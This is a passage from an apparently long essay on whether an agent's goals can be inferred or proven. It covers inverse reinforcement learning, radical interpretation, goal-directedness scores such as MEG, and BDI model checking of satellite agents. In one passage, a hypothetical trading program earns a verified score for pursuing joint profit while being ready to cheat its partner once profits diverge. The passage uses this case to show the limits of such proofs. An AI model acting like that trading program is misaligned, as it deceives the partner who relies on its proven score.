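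Agents that make random mistakes can reveal more than perfect ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2021) consider agents that choose every action with some probability and choose better actions more often. For a mouse with 100 places and 4 moves in each, the reward function has 400 entries. The policy has only 300 independent probabilities, so it leaves 100 numbers in the reward function undetermined. Cao and colleagues proved that observing two such agents with the same rewards determines those rewards up to an added constant, if the agents have different discount factors or live in different environments, and the difference is rich enough.

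These agents' mistakes also reveal the scale of the rewards, provided we know how noisy the agents are. If two moves lead to the same future and the mouse chooses them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, then their rewards differ by λ × ln 4, or about 1.39λ, where λ measures the mouse's noise. We can't work out λ from the choices alone, because a noisy mouse that cares a lot about cheese can make the same choices as a steadier one that cares less.

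### If nobody knows how well the agent plans

All of this depends on knowing the planner. Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong one can be about it. If one assumes that the agent plans perfectly, a correct inference is guaranteed only if it does. If one instead assumes the standard model of noisy planning, the policies that are optimal under the inferred rewards will still be the right ones, provided the agent chooses the best actions most often and every action sometimes. But for the rewards to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, the model can be wrong only about how noisy the agent is.

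Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if we assume nothing about an agent's planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. They treat an agent as a pair (p, R), which fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So if any planner is allowed, knowing the policy doesn't rule out any reward function. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because one can choose a planner that returns the observed behavior in those environments too.

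This ambiguity would be a problem for anyone who wanted to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a helper's regret by how much less reward it gets than the best policy would. They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. Knowing the agent's policy doesn't rule out that reward function.

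Most of the planners that make this theorem true are very strange. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because for any policy π, three strange planner-reward pairs are nearly as simple as an explanation of π can be.

- **The indifferent planner with zero reward.** The planner returns π whatever the reward is, and the reward is always 0. The agent wants nothing.
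- **The greedy planner with a reward for whatever the agent does.** The reward is 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The agent wants to do exactly what it does.
- **The same pair with both signs reversed.** The reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The agent hates everything it does.

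They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Suppose the shortest program for π has 5,000 bits, and each conversion between a pair and a policy takes at most 100 bits of code. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces π, so the pair must take at least 4,900 bits. Otherwise, the pair and the conversion code would form a program for π shorter than 5,000 bits. Each of the strange pairs can be constructed from π with at most 100 extra bits, so it takes at most 5,100. Therefore, no pair that fits, however sensible, can be more than 200 bits shorter than any of the strange ones.

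Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward together fit an agent's behavior, so do the opposite reward and a planner that reverses its sign. The second description is longer by about two minus signs at most.

It is a theorem that any reward function fits any policy, and another that the three pairs fit. The claims about simplicity are also theorems, but they assume a programming language in which the conversions are short. Not every language meets this assumption, since one could design a language that encodes a favorite explanation in a single bit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that reasonable languages do meet it, because each conversion needs only a few basic operations, but they don't have a definition of "reasonable" that would settle the matter.

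They also conjecture, on qualitative evidence, that for humans the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the strange ones. A sensible account of a person must specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what they will pay, and why the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even in the same person on different occasions.

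This conjecture seems false for some programs. If a mouse finds cheese in a million mazes with a short search routine, the shortest program for its policy may well consist of that routine and a line that identifies cheese. "It wants cheese and plans well" would then be about as simple as the strange explanations, so simplicity alone still would not single it out.

Another option is to count running time as well as length. The greedy planner then looks inefficient, because it has to work out what π would do once for every action it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a planner that can read the reward function's code can find π there and run it only once. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the three pairs above, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

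### Two mice

The mouse that always moves toward the cheese may want cheese and plan well, or it may hate cheese and plan backward. In the second case, it could have the reversed map from the earlier example and score cheese at −1. It would then pick the move it expects to lead away from the cheese, and reach the cheese every time.

Another mouse always goes left, whether the cheese is on the left or the right. It may want to be on the left side and plan perfectly, or it may want cheese but have a strong bias toward turning left. An experimenter could build a maze in which the only way to reach the left side is to turn right first. If the mouse turns right, a simple habit of turning left can't explain its behavior, but it could still want cheese and have a bias toward paths that end on the left side. Each experiment can rule out particular biases, but some other bias will always fit the results.

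Even if the partner can predict all the mouse's moves, the difference matters when somebody is going to change the mouse. Training the left-going mouse out of its bias would send it to the cheese if it wanted cheese, but would change nothing if it had no bias. Correcting the reversed map would make the cheese-hating mouse avoid cheese. The difference also matters to a partner who wants to do the mouse a favor and has to decide whether to bring it cheese or carry it to the left side.

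### Is there anything more to know?

Philosophers found a similar problem in translation. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist translates it as "rabbit". But an undetached part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, so the speaker's "yes" and "no" answers to "Gavagai?" fit "undetached rabbit-part" equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine thought there was no fact about which translation is right, not just that the right one is hard to discover.

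Davidson extended this to what speakers believe. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote him, an interpreter who starts from scratch has to work out what a speaker believes and what their words mean at the same time. A wrong guess about one can make up for a wrong guess about the other, just as a wrong guess about what the mouse wants can make up for a wrong guess about its map.

Assuming that the agent is rational may not prevent this. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis calls the person being interpreted Karl. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, defends Lewis's claim that all the evidence Karl ever receives and all the choices he ever makes are compatible with radically different beliefs and desires, even if he always updates his beliefs correctly and chooses what he expects to be best. The cheese-hating mouse, for example, is perfectly rational given its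 map. It keeps finding cheese where it expected none, which ought to make it doubt the map, but we can give it starting beliefs on which every such surprise has some other cause.

Well-known theorems by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage seem to contradict Lewis. They show that if an agent's choices satisfy certain conditions, only one system of beliefs and desires makes those choices maximize expected utility. Elliott argues that the two don't conflict, because "choices" means different things in the theorems and in Lewis's work. The earlier mouse example suggests why this difference matters. An observer who sees the mouse go left can't conclude that it chose cheese over no cheese without already knowing where the mouse thought "left" would take it.

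Lewis's solution was that some beliefs and desires are more eligible than others, and the correct interpretation must use eligible ones. Without such a rule, very odd interpretations are possible, such as one on which a person believes that the universe is empty outside the small region they can perceive and affect. Robert Williams describes this example in Imperfect Cognitions' *the nature of representation interview* (2015) and calls it the bubble puzzle in *Representational scepticism* (2016). In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci reject the project of deriving what people think from their evidence, their dispositions to act and the requirements of rationality. They argue that it faces problems whether a body of evidence permits several rational opinions or only one.

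Dennett treats a system as a rational agent and sees how well this predicts its behavior, which he calls the intentional stance. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report, he holds that any system whose behavior this predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. The assumption of rationality is then part of what it means to have a goal, so nobody who takes this stance would consider "It hates cheese and plans backward" as a rival hypothesis about the mouse that finds the cheese. The version with the reversed map is harder to dismiss, since that mouse plans well, but an interpreter who also expects beliefs to be mostly accurate will reject it.

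This works well for the successful mouse but is less convincing for the one that always goes left. An interpreter who expects rationality will conclude that this mouse wants to be on the left side. Economists who infer preferences from choices face the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people who fail at something they could have achieved didn't necessarily want to fail. Interpreters can allow for some irrationality, but they can't tell from the behavior how much to allow for.

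Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two forms of interpretationism. On the stronger form, having beliefs consists in being suitably interpretable as having them. On the weaker form, the two always go together. If the stronger form is right, once the partner has the best interpretation, there is nothing further to discover. Elliott says the usual view is that if several interpretations tie for best, the truth is indeterminate between them. An agent could still prove anything that all the tied interpretations agree on. But if it wants cheese on one interpretation and the left side on another, it could not prove that it wants either.

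In *Radical Interpretation PS*, his postscript to the original paper, Lewis added that one shouldn't always interpret an individual in isolation. He says that Karl might desire fame even if the best interpretation of Karl alone wouldn't include that desire. It is enough that Karl is in a state that, in people generally, is best interpreted as a desire for fame. So if the left-going mouse has the same internal state that makes other mice look for cheese, we might say that it wants cheese and something has gone wrong. This requires looking inside the mouse and choosing which other mice to compare it with, and a designer who had deliberately built the mouse to go left would object to comparing it with ordinary ones.

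### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People constantly judge what others want and how rational they are, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

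A few assumptions greatly narrow the possible explanations for the mouse that finds cheese in a million mazes. Requiring the planner to do better than chance at getting reward rules out the indifferent planner with zero reward, because all policies do equally well when every reward is zero. It also rules out "hates cheese, plans backward". It doesn't rule out the greedy planner with a reward for whatever the mouse does, because that agent gets the highest possible reward at every step. Requiring the reward function to be simple on its own could exclude this explanation. "Cheese is good" is short, whereas a reward for each correct move in each maze must encode how to solve the mazes.

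Neither requirement is enough alone, but together they favor "it wants cheese and plans well", which nearly everyone would say of this mouse. I see no good reason for a partner to refuse these assumptions in such a case, though refusing them wouldn't be a mathematical error.

The same assumptions imply that the mouse that always goes left wants to be on the left side, but people could reasonably disagree with that conclusion. One improvement is to learn about the planner separately, by watching mice whose goals are already known. If hungry mice in general turn left too often, a bias becomes the more likely explanation. Skalse and Abate mention that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the rewards in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties. The approach also requires knowing some goals at the start, and that knowledge has to come from something other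 than behavior.

### Reading the code

A partner who has the agent's source code can look for the planner and the reward directly. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this seems to work. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She could fold, but she calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands.

One program that would lead Alice to call estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. If she runs this program, she wants money. Another program estimates her chance of winning from Bob's confident behavior and calls if it is below 50%. If she runs that one, she wants to lose, perhaps because she is attracted to Bob and hopes to flatter him. Alice takes the same action in both cases, but her goals are easy to tell apart by looking at the programs.

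Alice's goal is easy to read from the programs mainly because they have a variable named for the probability of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this method works only if such names are accurate. If the number in the second program is actually Bob's chance of winning, the same code describes an Alice with the opposite goal, who calls when that number is below 50% because she wants to win the money.

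Even if everyone agrees on what the variables stand for, the code may not determine the goal. Suppose a version of the planner mouse takes the move with the *lower* number. One reader may say the mouse wants cheese and the programmer typed "lower" by mistake. Another may say the number is a penalty and the mouse wants to avoid cheese. Both agree about everything the program does. List's test doesn't help, because swapping the signs would change the mouse's moves on either account.

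The convention that an agent wants whatever its final selection step favors would settle this. Under that convention, the mouse wants to avoid cheese, and "hates cheese, plans backward" is ruled out for the ordinary planner mouse. But the convention is still a normative assumption, though a smaller one than the earlier ones, because it rules out an error in the selection step. The rest of the program might give a reason to doubt that assumption. If another routine uses the same numbers to decide which routes to remember, and keeps the routes with high numbers, it becomes much more plausible that someone typed "lower" by mistake.

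The left-going mouse is a harder case. Suppose its program scores cheese at 1 and no cheese at −1, adds 5 to the score of any move to the left, and takes the move with the highest total. Even when the cheese is on the right, going left scores 4 and going right scores 1, so the mouse always goes left. The 5 could be part of what the mouse wants or a bias in how it pursues cheese. The program only adds two numbers, and the convention about the selection step doesn't determine which of them belongs to the goal.

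The partner can learn things from the code that it can't learn from the policy. Without the 5, the mouse would go to the cheese every time. A mouse that consisted of the single instruction "go left" would have the same policy but no cheese-seeking to uncover. If the partner is worried about what the mouse will do after a particular edit, it can get a proof about that edit without deciding what the mouse wants.

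To call one part of the program the goal, the partner also needs a theory of what goals do. On Lewis's view, as Elliott describes it, one starts with a theory of how beliefs and desires relate to evidence, choices and each other, then looks for the assignment of beliefs and desires to physical states that best fits the theory. For the ordinary planner mouse, even a crude theory is enough. Beliefs should change when the evidence changes, and desires should mostly stay the same and determine which predicted outcome the agent chooses. The record of where the cheese is changes whenever the cheese moves, so it is a belief, and the scoring rule is the desire. For the mouse with the added 5, the theory would also have to say how a desire to be on the left differs from a bias toward the left. It might say that a desire responds to where a path ends and a bias to the direction of the first step, but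 in this mouse's small grid, going left and ending up on the left are the same thing.

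## Measures that turn goal ascription into a calculation

A goal can be inferred from behavior only with assumptions about how the agent plans, so several researchers have written such assumptions into a formula in advance. They fix a set of utility functions that the agent might have and a model of how an imperfect agent chooses. The hypothesis that the agent pursues a utility function U then gives each action a probability, and anyone can calculate a score for how well these probabilities match the agent's policy. An agent could then prove to a partner, for example, that its score for U is above 0.6.

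Without such restrictions, every agent would pass. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) interpret a system as believing it is in a certain environment and wanting a certain event to happen at least once. An interpretation is acceptable if the system's policy gives that event the highest possible probability. They show that every policy has an acceptable interpretation, and that every deterministic policy has one for which it is the only optimal policy. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that after each action and observation, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of the same environment and goal. A partner would therefore learn nothing from a proof that some goal or other explains an agent's behavior.

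### Scoring the mouse

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy measures how random a policy's choices are. For each average utility that some policy could achieve under a given utility function U, they take the most random policy that achieves it. These policies serve as model agents, ranging from one that pursues U perfectly, through one that ignores it, to one that does as badly as possible. Taking the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does on U.

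The score of a policy π is the amount by which the best of these models beats random guessing at predicting π's actions:

MEG(π) = max over models m of E[ Σ ( log m(action | situation) − log(1 / number of options) ) ]

The sum is over the agent's decisions. E is the average over the situations π leads to and the actions it takes there, and the logarithms are natural.

For a single decision, each model agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero the agent acts at random, at infinity it always picks the best action, and at minus infinity it always picks the worst.

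Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and U is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model moves toward the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). It predicts the mouse best when this equals 0.8, which makes e^2β equal to 4 and β equal to log 2. The model then assigns a log-probability of log 0.8, or −0.22, to the moves toward the cheese, and log 0.2, or −1.61, to the others. The average is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69 every time, so the mouse scores 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. (It is a coincidence that β is also about 0.69.)

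A model with infinite β predicts with certainty that the mouse will go to the cheese, so a mouse that always does scores the full 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the model with β at minus infinity predicts it just as well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's result on U is accidental. They mention that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. A partner would certainly want that version, or at least want to know which sign applies.

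### What the theorems guarantee

MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding a constant to U, or multiplying it by any number except zero, doesn't change the score. A simpler method, which puts U straight into the exponential formula with β fixed at 1, lacks this property. It gives the perfect mouse's moves a log-probability of −0.13 under U and −0.018 under 2U, even though U and 2U describe the same preferences. The multiplier in the theorem can be −1, so the result also covers the mouse that avoids the cheese.

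They also prove that the score is never negative, is zero for an agent acting completely at random, and can't exceed the sum of the logs of the number of options at each decision. An agent reaches this maximum if its policy is uniquely best or uniquely worst. For twenty choices between two options, the maximum is about 13.9, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions it covers.

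An agent always scores zero for outcomes it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that in a grid with no cheese, zero is also the highest score any behavior could get, so all mice there are equally directed toward cheese. This isn't a serious problem if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading it, because a grid with no cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

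Another theorem concerns intermediate steps. If an agent can affect an outcome T only through some earlier variables S, then its score for the best-fitting utility function over S is at least as high as its score for the best-fitting one over T. An agent with a goal for next week therefore also counts as having one for tomorrow, so testers don't have to wait a week. But they can't tell from a high score whether they have found the agent's final aim or a step on the way.

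### Computing a score, and proving one

To compute a score for a known U, the algorithm starts with some β and finds the matching model policy by working backward from the last decision. It then compares the agent's average utility with the model's, raises β if the agent's is higher, lowers it if the model's is higher, and repeats. Prediction quality is a concave function of β, with a single peak, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a wrong answer. If U is unknown, the algorithm can represent it with a neural network and adjust the network and β together. This search can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

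An agent needs only a lower bound to prove that it has a high score. It can send a particular U and β, and the partner can recalculate how well they predict the policy. Proving that no utility function in some large class scores above 1 is much harder, because the claim covers every function in the class, and a search that found none may have got stuck before finding one.

The calculation assumes the policy is already known. The score depends only on what the agent does, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can compute it from the code of every possible program. The calculation also requires running other policies in the same environment to find the model's average utility. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this may be intractable in large environments.

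The experiments were small and used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent tries to get from the top left to the top right without stepping onto the cliff squares between them. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. With probability 0.3, the wind blows the agent one extra square toward the cliff.

One experiment extended the goal from one square to two, three and four. For optimal policies, the score for the true reward was 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, respectively. It mostly fell, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. When the neural network learned the utility function instead, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, since the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewarded only those predicted its behavior well. With the one-square goal, the network's score of 34.3 was below the 37.8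 for the true reward. The network could presumably have represented something close to that reward, so the search seems to have missed a better utility function.

In the other experiment, the agent took a random action some fraction of the time. As the fraction rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the score with the network's utility function fell from 26.1 to 2.9. A score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for an agent that acts randomly only a tenth of the time. The likely reason is the model of imperfect choice, in which agents rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward. An agent that moves at random is as likely to step toward the cliff as in any other direction, and the model allows for such steps only when β is very low. So an agent can score close to zero even when it is accurate to say that it pursues the reward with occasional slips.

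### Which variables and which situations

The score also depends on which outcomes U may refer to. The table below gives the highest score for several mice when U can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, only on which side the mouse ends up on, or on both that side and the cheese's location.

| Mouse | Getting the cheese | Final side | Final side and cheese location |
|---|---|---|---|
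| Always toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always away from it | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Toward it with probability 0.8 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

The first two columns of scores separate the mouse that goes to the cheese from the one that goes left. In the last column, every deterministic mouse gets the maximum, because a utility function that depends on both facts can reward whatever the mouse does in each situation. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. This is another form of the greedy planner with a reward for whatever the agent does. They avoid the problem by leaving the actions out of the list of variables. For the same reason, they don't think measuring a language model's goal-directedness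 with respect to the text it produces would be informative.

Leaving out too much causes the opposite error. Someone who measured only the final side would give the cheese-seeking mouse a score of zero.

The score also depends on which situations the agent visits. Imagine a mouse that chooses between two doors, each leading to a hundred rooms with cheese on one side. It is programmed to go to the cheese in every room behind door A and to toss a coin in every room behind door B. If it picks door A, it scores 69.3 for collecting cheese. If someone changes only its choice of door, it scores zero. The two mice would act identically in every room, but the formula averages over only the rooms that each one enters. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores this way. A partner could insist on starting the mouse behind each door in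 turn, but only if the partner knew about the doors.

Measuring an agent's goals is also harder when other agents are present. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for the same cheese, in which one sees the other move away and has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues model a single agent in a world that otherwise follows fixed probabilities, but the best move for each mouse depends on how it expects the other to reason. Game theory has tools for this, but the calculations grow exponentially. A partner that reacts to the agent's moves is part of the agent's environment, so a score measured with one partner may not apply with another.

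### Other measures

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates whether a single recorded path through a known environment more likely came from an agent, which acts to reach a goal, or a device, which only reacts to its inputs. In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing four colored balloons. A device's move depends only on its last move and the kind of square in front of it, and an agent heads for one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. The calculation starts with equal odds on agent and device and updates them by Bayes' rule.

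In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, when a triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion. But these figures depend heavily on the list of possible agents. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The odds are about a trillion to one that it was a device if agents can never change their goal, but about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent if they sometimes can. The calculation is correct in both cases. Orseau and colleagues say the probability is subjective and includes the observer's background knowledge, so a partner would have to accept the list of possible agents before accepting the proof.

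*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and then a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's score is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. If rewards can depend only on getting the cheese, the second method produces "always toward" half the time and "always away" half the time. Picking among the four tables at random produces each a quarter of the time, so those two mice score 2, and the mice that always go left or right score 0. If each combination of final side and cheese location instead has its own independent random reward, all four mice score 1, a score that gives no evidence of a goal. This seems like a better failure than MEG's, which gives all four the maximum when it uses the richer set of variables.

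In larger environments, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate the ratio. They also apply the idea to a language model's internal activations, comparing training on one randomly chosen token per text with training on every token. The classifier distinguished the two, even on a dataset it hadn't seen. One could prove what the classifier outputs for a given network, but this wouldn't prove that the output is close to the true ratio. Even the true ratio doesn't identify a goal.

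Another approach is to change how an agent's actions affect the world and check whether its behavior changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. In the paper's example, a mouse looking for cheese on ice ends up on the side it aims for with probability 0.75. If it learns that this probability has dropped to 0.25, it should start aiming for the side away from the cheese. To check whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position was only a means to the cheese.

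Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments of this kind recover every decision and every utility in a system, under five assumptions. One is that all agents respond optimally to every change they are told about. The theorem can therefore be used to identify what ideal agents want, but not to prove that an unfamiliar program is an ideal agent. A trained policy that no longer learns usually fails the test for agency, although the training process that produced it passes. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't determine which variables count as the "mechanisms" an experimenter may change, and that relabeling them can make the agent disappear from essentially the same model. The labels also depend on what the model includes. If it leaves out what the agent ultimately cares about, whatever leads directly to that is labeled "utility".

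Unlike MEG, this test can distinguish the planner mouse from the lookup table. If the experimenter corrects the planner's map when the ice changes, the planner adapts, whereas the table has no map to correct. But the experimenter makes that correction by editing the program. If the mouse instead had to detect the change through its senses, a larger table could also include the right response to what it sensed, and the test would again depend only on the policy.

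*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) treats the world as a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. Any pattern of cells can have preferences, and the agent and its inputs don't have to be identified in advance. The probability that a pattern has utility function u is proportional to the prior plausibility of u multiplied by the probability that someone who wanted to maximize u would have chosen that pattern. If a great many patterns serve u equally well, each is an unlikely choice, so an object that increases entropy, as nearly everything does, gets a low probability of wanting to. The calculation depends on subjective probabilities, and Oesterheld says there is no actual utility function for it to discover.

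Vanessa Kosoy tries to exclude explanations like the greedy planner by comparing their complexity. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she argues against Armstrong and Mindermann that one can infer a utility function from behavior alone. On her definition, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function and a set of starting beliefs such that every policy that does at least as well by them has a complexity at least g greater than their combined complexity. The complexity of something is the length of a program for it plus a penalty for the time and memory the program uses. Without that penalty, g would stay small, because a short program could find cheese by trying every plan and picking the best.

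A utility function that rewards the mouse for following its own table is about as complex as the table, so its g is roughly zero. "Cheese is good" is far simpler than a program that finds cheese quickly in a million mazes, so its g can be large. Kosoy conjectured that if g is large enough, the utility functions that fit an agent will rank nearly the same things as best, though she later thought her formal version was false. An agent would have difficulty proving that its g is large, because it would have to show that no simpler program does as well, including programs nobody has thought of.

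More recent work studies language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with the best it could do given its capabilities, so that 1 means full use of them and 0 means random performance. If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 because its nose is right only 80% of the time, it scores 1. If its nose were perfect and it still went to the cheese with probability 0.8, it would score 0.6, because it covers only 60% of the distance from random to perfect performance. Both mice score 0.19 on MEG. The newer measure is closer to what people mean by trying, but it requires an estimate of the agent's capabilities, and an underestimate can push the score above 1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents in altered environments and with several goals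 at once, and also probes their internal representations. Both papers rely on experiments and estimated quantities, so they provide evidence about a model rather than theorems.

### Is it a proof about a goal?

The best argument that a proven score concerns a goal relies on the interpretive reading, which requires a formal measure of how good an explanation is. MEG is one such measure. Its score depends only on behavior, just as whether a chess position is winning depends only on where the pieces are, but a player who can see all the pieces may still not know whether the position is winning. Similarly, someone with a million-entry table of an agent's behavior may learn something important from a proof that "it wants cheese" predicts nearly all the entries. The claim could also have been false, as it is for the mouse that always goes left.

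On the other hand, anyone who knows the policy and the environment could calculate the score, so the proof adds no fact about the agent that the policy leaves out. The lookup table and the planner get the same score, as do the mouse with the reversed map and a mouse that hates cheese and has a good map. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores describe how well a modeling framework fits a system, not an objective property of the system. A partner who will only meet the agent in situations the score covers would find a direct statement about behavior, such as "both sides make a profit in at least 95% of trades", more useful and easier to understand.

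A partner who wants to know how an agent will behave in other situations has more reason to ask about its goals, but the score is least reliable there. Suppose a trading program operates in a market where the two sides always earn the same amount. Joint profit is then exactly twice the program's own profit, and because doubling a utility function doesn't change the score, the program scores the same for both goals. It can prove that it scores as high as possible for pursuing joint profit, but so can a program that would cheat its partner as soon as their profits differed.

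## Agents whose goals are written into the program

Two trading programs with the same score can have different goals. A partner could tell the programs apart if their programmers had used a language in which every agent stores a list of its goals. In such a language, "goal" is a technical term, like "integer", and a claim about an agent's goals is a claim about what is on its list. This is probably the strongest argument that an agent's goals can be proven.

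Most of these languages follow the BDI model, which stands for beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's recorded information about itself and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, use a BDI language called Gwendolen. In a simplified version of its notation, a mouse that wants cheese could look like this:

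```
Initial goal:  have_cheese

Plans:
+!have_cheese : {B cheese(left)}  <- move(left)
+!have_cheese : {B cheese(right)} <- move(right)
```

Each line under "Plans" begins with a trigger, here the adoption of the goal have_cheese. The braces contain a condition on the mouse's beliefs (B stands for "believes"), and the instructions come after the arrow.

The mouse repeats the same cycle. It adds whatever its sensors report to its beliefs, for example cheese(right). Then it looks for a plan whose trigger matches one of its goals and whose condition matches its beliefs, here the second plan. Once it selects that plan, the goal is also an intention, and the mouse moves right. If its sensors then report that it has the cheese, it records the belief have_cheese and drops the goal. Otherwise it keeps the goal and tries again.

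### Checking the list

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define these words by the state of the running program. "G f" is true if f is in the agent's set of goals. "I f", for intention, is true if f is in that set and the agent has also selected a plan for it. "B f" is true if f follows from the stored beliefs by the language's rules of inference. Temporal logic adds the symbols □, for "at all future moments", and ◇, for "at some future moment". With these, one can write a property of the mouse that mentions its goal:

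□(¬B have_cheese ⇒ ◇(G have_cheese ∨ B have_cheese))

In words, whenever the mouse doesn't believe it has cheese, it will eventually either have the goal of getting some or believe it has some.

A model checker tests such a property against every possible run of the program. Fisher and colleagues built one called AJPF, which runs the agent on a modified Java virtual machine that can go back and take a different branch. A simulated environment chooses at random what the agent perceives, and the checker follows every possible choice. The method assumes that a run has finitely many states, so Rice's theorem does not rule this out.

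The checker would find a counterexample for this mouse. The mouse gets the cheese and drops its goal, and then somebody takes the cheese away. The belief have_cheese disappears, but nothing restores the goal, so the mouse may sit still forever. The programmer can fix this by adding a plan that adopts the goal again whenever that belief disappears. Dennis and colleagues verified a cruise-control agent that has a plan like this for its goal of driving at the speed limit.

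The property that Fisher and colleagues most want to establish is that an agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be dangerous. They write it as follows:

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬I φ

One property to check is that if an agent believes achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it will never intend φ. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a mouse that once believed there was a cat by the nest could never again intend to go there, even after seeing the cat leave. It would be more sensible to rule out the intention only while the mouse holds the belief. AJPF also can't check the formula as it stands, because its belief operator applies only to single facts and not to statements like "φ leads to bad". Dennis and colleagues checked simpler properties. For example, they proved that a car changes lanes to the right only if it believes that this is safe.

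### A satellite in formation

Dennis and colleagues' largest example is a program that controls satellites in low Earth orbit. The programmers had not written it with verification in mind. One satellite's goal is to take the middle position in a line. A BDI agent makes the decisions, and conventional control software calculates routes and fires the thrusters. Each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch to the other if one breaks.

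The checker examined only the BDI agent and fed it random reports in place of the rest of the satellite. The theorem says that the agent will eventually believe it is holding the middle position, assuming that whenever it asks for a route, it eventually believes it has one, and whenever it carries out a route, it eventually believes it has arrived. With no broken thrusters, the check covered 33 states and took 10 seconds on a laptop.

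When any of the three thrusters could break, Dennis and colleagues proved only that the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. This check covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour, 18 minutes and 42 seconds. They also proved that if repairs always work, the satellite will come to believe it is in position despite a breakage, but they proved this for only one particular thruster because including the other two made the problem too large to check in a reasonable time.

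Even so, the checking exposed mistakes that simulations and hardware tests had missed. For example, the program had no plan for a thruster that broke again after the agent had repaired it.

These satellite theorems are about beliefs, but Fisher and colleagues also verified that if a satellite notices it has left its path, it will form the intention to return. While trying to prove a related property, they found a bug in which a new order arriving at the wrong time could make the satellite try to go to two places at once. The verified property is about a goal, since it covers what the satellite is trying to do in every run that the model allows, including the runs in which it fails.

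### Choices and outcomes

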